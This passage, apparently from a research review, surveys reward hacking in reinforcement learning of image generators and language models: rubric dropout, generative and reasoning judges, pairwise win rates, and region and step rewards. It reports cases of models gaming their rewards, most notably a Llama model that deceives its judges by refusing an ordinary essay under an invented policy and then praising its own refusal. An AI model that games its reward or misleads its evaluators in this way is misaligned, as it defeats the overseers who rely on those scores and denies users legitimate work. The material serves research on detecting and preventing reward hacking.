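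Models discover some reward weaknesses more easily than others during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a language-model judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. The model exploited the bias in six of eight runs. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 116 when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and between steps 460 and 478 when it was much rarer in good answers. If image training behaves similarly, a model would exploit a bias toward vivid colour early, because many good pictures are already colourful.

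### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step and calculates the reward from the remaining criteria. It scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra judging.

One study trained language models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger "gold" judge. With the full rubric, the largest model's gold score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

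Dropping about half the criteria left the peak almost unchanged but made the later decline smaller. The table shows the largest model's gold scores.

| Benchmark and training | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

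A reward that resists overoptimization better should produce this pattern, and the pattern held when Yang and colleagues extended these runs to two full passes through the training data. But dropout only slowed the decline in the gold score. On the science benchmark, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the average score late in training on the medical benchmark fell below the full rubric's, probably because the criteria left at each step didn't cover everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

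Repeated criteria weaken the protection. If two questions check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these results come from one run per setting. *RubricArmor* (2026), a complementary approach for language models, repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

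All these dropout results are about text. Ban and colleagues use image checklists that average 18 faithfulness questions per prompt. That is enough to sample from, but they score the full list every time during training.

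## Generative and reasoning reward models

Unlike checklist judges, which answer many narrow questions, other VLM reward models give a single overall verdict. Many use a regression head, a small added layer that converts the network's internal features into a number. A generative reward model has no such layer and takes the reward from the VLM's ordinary output, the next word. Some generative judges compare two images instead of scoring one, and reasoning judges write out an assessment before they decide.

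Supporters argue that a regression head wastes much of what the VLM learned in pretraining, that comparing two images is easier than scoring one alone, and that a model that must justify a high score is harder to exploit. The experiments show that these changes often produce a better training reward, but few test whether image quality holds up longer as training continues.

### Taking the reward from the word "yes"

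At ByteDance, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, built generative judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters. The judge receives a prompt $y$, a reference image $x_1$, a new image $x_2$ and an instruction $i$ that lists criteria such as correct objects, lettering and style. It answers whether the new image is better than the reference, and the reward is the probability of "yes":

$$r = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, y, i)$$

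Before reward training, the researchers generate up to 16 images per prompt and use the judge to pick the best ones as references. They then train the generator with ReFL, which follows the gradient of the reward.

This reward is closer to a regression head than it sounds. A VLM scores each possible next word by multiplying its final features $h$ by that word's weight vector. If only "yes" and "no" are likely answers, then

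$$P(\text{"yes"}) \approx \sigma\big((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h\big)$$

A simple regression head computes $w \cdot h$, so it and the generative judge both reduce the same kind of features to one number. However, the judge starts from weights that already distinguish "yes" from "no", which may help it use its pretraining.

Its reward also has an upper limit. The slope of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99, so the reward gives a weaker training signal for images that already clearly beat their reference. This could slow overoptimization, but Wu and colleagues do not test whether it does.

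The judge also learned to explain its answers from explanations written by another VLM. Some training examples put the answer first and others put the reasons first. When the judge trains a generator, it uses the answer-first format to save time, so it produces the reward before writing any reasons. Learning to explain could still have improved the answer. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the reasoning judge UnifiedReward-Think, reports that a judge trained to reason also becomes more accurate when it answers without written reasoning.

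### Judge size and judge format

Wu and colleagues' main measure comes from people, who checked whether images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The maximum score is 100.

| Judge size | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1B | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2B | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4B | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8B | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26B | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Larger judges were also more accurate. The 1B judge matched human choices from other datasets 69.1% of the time, and the 26B judge matched them 80.9% of the time.

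A second set of runs kept the judge at 8B and changed its format:

| Format of the 8B judge | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Regression head, one image | 80.7 | 70.8 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 81.0 | 71.6 |
| Probability of "yes", compared with a reference | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| The same, trained on written reasons | 83.6 | not reported |

On Seedream, the regression head alone gave 6.6 of the 9.5 points gained with all the changes. Going from 1B to 26B added 9.9 points, while the format changes together added 2.9. The gains were closer on FLUX.1-dev, at 2.9 points for size and 2.2 for format. When Wu and colleagues used the two worst of 16 candidates as references instead of the two best, Seedream's score fell from 83.6 to 80.6. With only 240 prompts, differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

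These scores are good evidence that the generators learned to draw more of what people asked for, but they don't measure reward hacking or show whether image quality peaked earlier in training.

### Reading resistance from the spread of rewards

Wu and colleagues say they resolved reward hacking, citing the variance of the reward during training. With 2B judges, rewards from the generative version varied more than those from the regression version. Among generative judges, the 26B version's rewards still varied widely late in training, while the spread of rewards from the 1B and 2B versions had narrowed. Wu and colleagues conclude that generators trained on the larger judges were still exploring and had not collapsed.

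Variance is a weak measure of this because it depends on the judge as well as the images. Even two judges that both output probabilities can produce different variances for the same images, since a more confident judge gives more answers close to 0 or 1. *RewardDance* reports no measure of variety among the images, no held-out scores and no human ratings from different points in training. Its claim to have resolved hacking therefore has no direct support.

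Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) interpret the spread differently in *RationalRewards*. They present a gradually shrinking spread as a sign of stable training and treat the persistently wide spread of a competing reward as a fault.

One comparison suggests that the spread of rewards within a group can be a poor predictor of the final result. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the same image editor with identical settings on their own 9B judge and on EditScore-72B. By step 300, the within-group standard deviation had fallen by 14.9% with their judge and by 50.5% with EditScore. Yet the two editors scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark, and each was slightly ahead on one language version of a second benchmark.

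### How trivial differences become large advantages

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute gaming to the training method as well as the judge. Reward models often give nearly equal scores to images for the same prompt. Group-relative training scales updates by $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, so trivial differences become large advantages. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it drives generators to exploit small errors in the reward.

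Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in the group. The reward for image $i$ in a group of $G$ is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}[x_i \succ x_j]$$

Win rates can range from 0 to 1 even when scores are nearly equal. But the method then divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of the wider range. The table shows two invented groups of four images, with evenly spaced scores in the first and image D further ahead in the second. The win rates are calculated assuming that the judge prefers the higher-scoring image.

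| Image | Even scores | Advantage | Scores with D ahead | Advantage | Win rate in both groups | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | −1.34 | 0.700 | −0.85 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.701 | −0.45 | 0.701 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.702 | +0.45 | 0.702 | −0.28 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.703 | +1.34 | 0.709 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

In the first group, a difference of only 0.003 between the best and worst images produces full-size advantages, and using win rates instead of scores doesn't change them. In the second group, win rates reduce D's advantage from 1.70 to 1.34. The effect can be larger in groups of eight, the size Wang and colleagues used. An image that scores far above seven equally scored images gets an advantage of 2.65 from its score, while the top image in a strict ranking gets 1.53 from its win rate.

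Win rates can limit the influence of an exploit that earns an exceptionally high score, but they protect less against a small, consistent bias. If the judge always picks the slightly darker of two similar images, the darkest one wins every comparison and gets the largest advantage.

Some evidence also suggests that dividing by the standard deviation is not a general cause of gaming. In the GARDO experiments, removing that step alone made little difference, although those runs used text legibility and object accuracy as rewards rather than preference scores.

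### What pairwise win rates changed

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on several single-image rewards and on comparisons by UnifiedReward-Think. As a control, they also converted scores from the single-image judge UnifiedReward into win rates, which changed the form of the reward but not the judge.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
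| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| UnifiedReward-Think comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, but most of its advantage came with the switch from UnifiedReward to UnifiedReward-Think. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench and 0.9 on GenEval, and switching models added another 5.1 and 2.4. UnifiedReward may have been easy to improve on, since it gave both images the same score in 92 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and flawed images.

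The evidence on reward gaming itself is mainly sample images. With HPSv2, image quality collapsed around step 160 and the images became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward's scores, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style as the reward rose. Converting the same scores to win rates made this drift much weaker, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that relative comparison makes training more stable.

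The held-out scores do not show this damage clearly. In the HPSv2 and UnifiedReward runs, the final PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores were all higher than the base model's. Either these scorers did not detect the damage, or the checkpoints they scored had little of it. The study reports no held-out scores over time, no measure of variety and no human ratings of the trained generators' images.

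When Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's choices at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, so the method tolerates occasional errors. But random errors partly cancel out, unlike a consistent bias toward dark images, so the experiment does not test whether the method resists gaming.

The comparisons take more computing time but remain practical. Calculating the rewards for one step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16.

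### Training on judges that reason first

Several studies have trained image generators on judges that write an assessment before giving a score. The 8B judge in *RationalRewards* scores faithfulness to the prompt, visual quality and lettering separately on a scale from 1 to 4, and justifies each score before giving it.

Wang and colleagues built the 8B judge from existing human choices between images. They told a larger VLM which image people had preferred and asked it to explain why. They kept only the explanations, about 72%, from which the same VLM could recover the preference without being told. They then trained the judge to write such explanations without seeing the human choice.

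They used DiffusionNFT to train three generators and compared this judge with two other rewards. One was Qwen3-VL-32B, a general VLM four times as large that can also reason but had no such preference training. The other was the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT, which combines scalar scorers. The table shows the average of the ten category scores on UniGenBench++.

| Training reward | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image |
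|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 |
| Several scalar scorers | 60.1 | 59.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| RationalRewards | 67.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 |

The paper's overall scores match these averages for the base models but are up to 4.8 points higher for some of the trained generators. The reasoning judges do better with either set of numbers.

Training on RationalRewards did less damage than training on the scalar scorers, most clearly in the scores for requested style. The scalar scorers lowered these scores by 9 to 12 points on all three generators, while RationalRewards kept them within a point of the base model's or raised them. In the sample images, quality also declined as the reward rose under the scalar scorers, but not under RationalRewards.

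With the judge as the reward, the lettering score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 15.2 to 10.1, even though lettering is one of the judge's criteria. The scalar scorers raised it to 21.8.

Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to reasoning, because a model that must explain each score should be less likely to give a high one without visible evidence. Their experiment cannot isolate this effect, since RationalRewards also differs from the scalar scorers in size, training data and criteria. A fair control would be the same 8B VLM, trained on the same human choices to give scores without explanations.

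Before giving a score, Bai and colleagues' judge writes a rubric for the particular prompt and image, answers yes or no to each item and summarizes the answers. Training with this judge as the reward raised GenEval scores from 0.66 to 0.73 on FLUX.1-dev and from 0.66 to 0.72 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Scores also rose on DPG-Bench and TIIF-Bench. All three benchmarks measure much the same thing as the judge's rubric, and the study does not include a version of the judge that scores without reasoning.

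The judge's training objective could affect gaming because it stops rewarding a wider gap between the scores of a good and a bad image once they are far enough apart. Bai and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry-style objective kept pushing these scores toward opposite ends of the scale, even when the judge already ranked the images correctly. If many good images then score close to the maximum, a group will often contain near-ties, and group-relative training magnifies the small differences between them. Bai and colleagues do not test whether their own objective reduces gaming.

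Two other studies leave the same gap. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with two judges and scored 68.9 on UniGenBench with UnifiedReward-Think and 74.0 with its successor, UnifiedReward-Flex. Both judges are reasoning models, so the result shows only that a better reasoning judge helps. *UniGen-1.5* (2025) averages UnifiedReward's score with three other rewards, so its training results don't isolate the effect of any one judge.

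No published study appears to have trained the same image generator on two judges that differ only in whether they reason, so the claim that reasoning itself protects image training from reward hacking is untested.

The drift toward dark images in the *Pref-GRPO* experiments may be a counterexample. *UniGen-1.5* reports that UnifiedReward writes brief reasoning before it gives a score from 1 to 5. If the *Pref-GRPO* experiments used it the same way, the drift happened under a judge that reasoned before scoring.

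### The matched comparison in language models

Language-model researchers have run the experiment that is missing for image models, and a reasoning judge did not prevent gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. They then trained language models for up to 1,200 steps, using each judge's scores as the reward.

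Every model trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. The training judge gave most of them nearly perfect scores, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor a rubric that the gold judge wrote for each request prevented it.

Gold scores kept rising with reasoning judges. Higher accuracy alone does not explain this. The 4B reasoning judge led to much higher gold scores than the 14B judge without reasoning, despite agreeing slightly less with the gold judge (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

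When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive both judges. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused, citing an invented policy against such essays, and then added a note praising its refusal. The model used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not stop it. GPT-4.1 also preferred the model's answers to those of a much stronger model in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

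The reasoning judges' apparent advantage depended on how they had learned to reason. By default, they first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, gold scores rose and fell much as they did without reasoning. Imitation may have given the small judges the same weaknesses as the gold judge, so a trick that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. Gold scores were higher with longer reasoning, but the deception appeared in the results with the longest reasoning.

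The study also tested pairwise win rates, calculated with the Pref-GRPO formula. A model trained on comparisons by a judge without reasoning still gamed the judge severely. The model trained on a reasoning judge's comparisons again learned to deceive, this time by inventing extra requirements that only its own answer met.

An image generator cannot give its judge a written argument in the same way, but it can draw text in the image that the judge and any held-out VLM will read.

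## Rewards for image regions and denoising steps

Researchers call a reward "dense" when it provides more detailed training feedback than one score per image. The term covers both region rewards, which mark where an image is flawed, and step rewards, which assign credit to the denoising steps that helped produce the image.

Standard Flow-GRPO makes neither distinction. Leaving out clipping and penalties, the update to the generator's weights has the form

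$$\sum_{t}\sum_{h,w} A_t(h,w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(x_{t-1}(h,w)\mid x_t\big)$$

where $A_t(h,w)$ is the advantage at denoising step $t$ and location $(h,w)$. The gradient term is the change in weights that makes the generator's output at that step and location more likely. In standard training the advantage is the same everywhere. A region reward varies it across the image, and a step reward varies it over time.

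Region and step rewards could both be harder to game than a single score. With one score for the whole image, an attractive sky raises the credit given to a deformed hand, much as strengths offset faults in a weighted sum. A region reward can reduce the hand's credit, and a step reward can reduce the credit for late denoising steps that only add gloss to a finished composition.

### Training on maps of flaws

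In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on RichHF-18K, a dataset of generated images that people scored and marked for flaws. The VLM produces four scores and two heatmaps, one for artifacts and one for mismatches with the prompt. Their training method, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a heatmap-based reward at each location to the image's overall score. It then calculates the advantage by comparing rewards at the same location across the images in a group.

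They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,300 iterations with and without the maps and tested it on DrawBench:

| Training reward | ImageReward | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and maps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The maps improved all three held-out scores and increased the gain in ImageReward by a third. But the comparison uses only automatic scores from the end of training, so it does not show whether the maps delayed a decline or whether people preferred the images.

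It is also unclear how much the maps penalized flaws. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that ImageDoctor's public training code uses the map only as a mask. The code multiplies the image's overall advantage $A$ by $1-H(h,w)$, where $H$ is the predicted severity of the flaw. If an image has an advantage of −1 and contains a deformed hand with a severity of 0.8, the hand gets −0.2 while the parts without flaws get −1. Training therefore discourages the deformed hand less than everything around it.

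Zhang and colleagues designed a different method, BoxFlow-GRPO. Their detector draws a box around each flaw and rates its importance from 1 to 100. The reward at a location is

$$R(h,w) = R - \sigma_R\,\big(0.5\,W_{\text{art}}(h,w) + 0.05\,W_{\text{mis}}(h,w)\big)$$

where $R$ is the image's overall score and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. $W_{\text{art}}$ and $W_{\text{mis}}$ are the importance, divided by 100, of the worst artifact and the worst mismatch covering that location. Mismatches get a smaller coefficient because their boxes are about ten times as large on average.

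They trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps and measured realism with Forensic-Chat, a model that distinguishes real images from generated ones. The table gives the average probability that Forensic-Chat assigned to "real".

| Training reward | Realism |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.211 |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | 0.149 |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 with defect boxes | 0.228 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 0.201 |
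| ImageDoctor, scores and map | 0.199 |

This is the clearest evidence that a region reward can prevent overoptimization. Training on UnifiedReward alone made images drift toward illustration and anime, and adding the boxes prevented this loss of realism. Training with the boxes also slightly improved PickScore, CLIP score, HPSv3 and the image-quality score DeQA over the base model. ImageDoctor's map made almost no difference to realism, which fits the weakness of the mask.

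However, the boxes add a second judge as well as information about location. A fairer control would subtract the same total penalty from the whole image's score. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from detecting flaws, as with ArtifactReward, rather than from locating them. The result also depends on tuning, since only one of three pairs of coefficients improved all five scores. People did not rate the trained generator's images, and none of the five scores measures variety among images for the same prompt.

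The penalty is also too small to prevent strengths elsewhere in the image from offsetting a flaw. Even for an artifact of maximum importance, it is only half a standard deviation. If an image scores one standard deviation above average and the other seven in its group have no flaw at that location, the advantage there is still positive. Training therefore still encourages the flaw, though less strongly than it would without the penalty.

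Errors in the maps also leave room for overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues' detector found at least one artifact in 44% of test images that people had marked as free of them. It located artifacts almost as consistently as a second group of annotators did, but people often disagreed about where a flaw began and ended. Even at a lenient threshold, ImageDoctor's map flagged only 14% of the RichHF-18K images that had mismatches. A generator isn't penalized for flaws that the map misses, and it could avoid false alarms by drawing fewer hands and faces.

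### Where the map comes from

Some methods assign rewards to image regions without detecting flaws. *STAR* (2026) distributes a PickScore reward according to the generator's attention, giving more weight to regions linked to key parts of the prompt. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) uses the gradient of the reward model, which is largest where a small change to the image would most affect the score.

Both methods focus the update on places that are relevant to the prompt or affect the score, but they still use the original score to judge images. If the scorer overrates saturated colour, its gradient could concentrate training on the places where more saturation raises the score fastest. These maps may help a generator learn the right details sooner, but they cannot reveal flaws that the scorer does not detect.

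Purely local rewards have a further problem, because a picture can have well-drawn parts and a poor composition. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), a method for image editing, therefore mixes each region's advantage with the advantage of the whole image:

$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{region}}$$

Training gradually increases $\alpha$, giving regional scores more weight once the generator has begun to learn from the overall score. The method combines regional and overall scores because regional scores alone can weaken composition, naturalness and the preservation of a subject's identity.

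*FinPercep-RM* (2025) is a reward model for super-resolution, the task of turning a low-resolution photograph into a sharp one. It is based on the hypothesis that reward hacking occurs because reward models miss local defects. A decoder maps how likely and how severe defects are at each location, and the overall score depends on that map, so a patch of false texture should lower the score of the whole image. Training begins with coarse rewards that vary little and moves toward finer ones that vary more.

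Hong and colleagues' experiments partly support the hypothesis, since scorers that could not distinguish clean images from deformed ones did not prevent deformities. But exploits other than local defects, such as a glossy style or the same face in every picture, may have no faulty region for a map to mark.

### Spreading one score over the steps

Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, estimate how much each denoising step contributed to the finished image. They measure the similarity between the partly denoised image and the final one, and give more credit to steps that increase it. To reduce noise in this estimate, they average over windows of five steps. If $w_t$ is a step's share of the progress and $r$ is the final score, the step's reward is $w_t r$. The shares add up to 1, so

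$$\sum_t w_t\,r = r$$

The method spreads the scores over the denoising steps without changing an image's total reward or the generator that would maximize it. Liao and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method introduces no new goal. But it also leaves the scorer's errors open to gaming. If the scorer rates a deformed image above a clean one, the deformed image still gets the higher total reward.

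The method's main benefit is faster learning. In experiments with four preference scores, it reached a given reward with fewer scored images, improving efficiency by 25–100%. A simpler alternative, which scored a prediction of the final image at each step, did much worse because reward models are inaccurate on noisy predictions.

Liao and colleagues also interpret gains on held-out scores as evidence against reward hacking. When they trained on HPSv2 with DanceGRPO, adding CoCA raised the HPSv2 score (multiplied by 100) only from 37.13 to 37.20. CLIP score rose from 35.89 to 36.66 and PickScore from 22.32 to 22.47, while the aesthetic score fell from 6.37 to 6.34. The comparison is useful because the proxy reward is almost equal with and without CoCA, but the differences are small and the two scorers that improved are related to HPSv2. The comparison also lacks human ratings and a measure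 of variety.

### Giving each stage its own goal

Other step methods do change the objective. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PAST*, add an "intrinsic" reward for moving away from the initial noise:

$$R_{\text{int}} = \lVert x_t - x_T \rVert^2$$

Here $x_T$ is the initial noise and $x_t$ is the partly denoised image. The reward has most weight early, while a KL penalty gains weight later. The method also stops generation once the image seems clean and the parts of the prompt have stopped shifting position in it. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method cut the time to reach an aesthetic score of 6 from 6.7 hours to 2.2 hours.

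The paper bases its claim that the intrinsic reward alone reduces hacking on example pictures, in which styles and backgrounds look less uniform. But in another of its experiments, using the intrinsic reward without the KL penalty could cause collapse. This is plausible because distance from noise doesn't measure image quality or agreement with the prompt.

Yan and colleagues measured held-out quality for the complete method. When both generators had an aesthetic score of 6.50 and used every denoising step, PAST scored only slightly higher than the standard method, DDPO, with 21.84 versus 21.72 on PickScore and 1.01 versus 1.00 on ImageReward. Its images were also slightly more varied. These results suggest a small reduction in side effects, but they do not show that the intrinsic reward caused it.

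The same lead researchers make a broader argument about timing. In *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026), they propose training only on the middle steps. Early images are too noisy for the final score to identify useful changes, they argue, while late changes mostly overfit small details. In *Explore or Converge?* (2026), they instead give each stage its own reward:

- Early steps earn reward for moving away from the initial noise.
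- Middle steps earn the final score plus a bonus for changing the predicted image in ways that improve its match to the prompt.
- Late steps lose reward for departing from the base model's output for the same prompt.

"Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models" measures reward hacking by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each model reaches an aesthetic score of about 6, then comparing the models on other scores. DDPO gives every denoising step the final image's score, DPOK adds a KL penalty, and TDPO learns a separate estimate of expected reward for each step. LPIPS measures how varied the images are.

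| Method | Aesthetic score (trained) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| Stage-guided | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

The methods reached similar proxy rewards, so this is much better evidence of resistance than faster learning would be. The stage-guided method ranked first or second on all 12 held-out measures and also did better than DPOK, which had a KL penalty. The other measures held up well until the aesthetic score approached 7 during training, then declined slightly. People also preferred the method's images when it was used to train SDXL and FLUX on PickScore.

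Step-level credit alone does not explain the result, because TDPO also works at the step level and did worse than DDPO on eight of the 12 measures. The stage-guided method also adds an exploration bonus and a pull toward the base model, which acts much like a KL penalty. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, the middle-stage reward alone raised the held-out aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.73, and all three stages raised it to 5.81. The pull toward the base model therefore explains little of that gain, but the test does not separate the effect of the exploration bonus from that of applying the final score only in the middle stage.

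The best denoising steps to constrain may depend on the kind of damage to be prevented. DiverseGRPO puts its penalty on the earliest steps because they determine most of the variety among images, while the stage-guided method restrains the last steps to protect details. A method that protects only one stage may leave the other open to reward hacking.

### Speed and resistance

Most of the evidence for step rewards is about faster learning. CoCA and PAST both show clear gains in efficiency but only small held-out differences at similar proxy rewards. A faster method can also overoptimize after fewer training steps, so a developer who keeps the old training length may get worse images. The main exception is the stage-guided experiments, which show protection against overoptimization but also give the generator new goals.

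The argument that region rewards resist overoptimization depends more on their detecting flaws that the overall score misses. That argument is direct, but its strongest support is one automatic realism measure in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with and without boxes.

More detailed rewards can also create new exploits. An example comes from software agents that operate websites, not from image generation. Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, trained language models to choose the next action on a web page, such as clicking a button. Their "sparse" reward gave 1 point for a fully correct action and 0.1 for choosing only the right type of action, plus 0.1 for the correct format. They compared it with two denser rewards:

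- A fully dense reward gave partial credit for any textual similarity to the correct action. The average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6, then fluctuated as the model's answers shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat the most common click in its prompts.
- A mixed reward required an exact match for the type of action but gave partial credit for its details. The model learned to keep writing actions after the marker that should have ended its answer.

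Training with the sparse reward was more stable and produced a better agent. The sparse reward also deducted 0.9 points for any text after the end marker. If the mixed reward had no such penalty, that could explain the endless actions better than partial credit does.

The repeated click is the more relevant warning for image training. That useless action earned partial credit because it resembled a correct one. An image model could similarly earn credit for moving away from noise, or for producing few flagged regions, without ever producing a good picture. CoCA avoids this risk because it divides the final score without adding credit for partial success.
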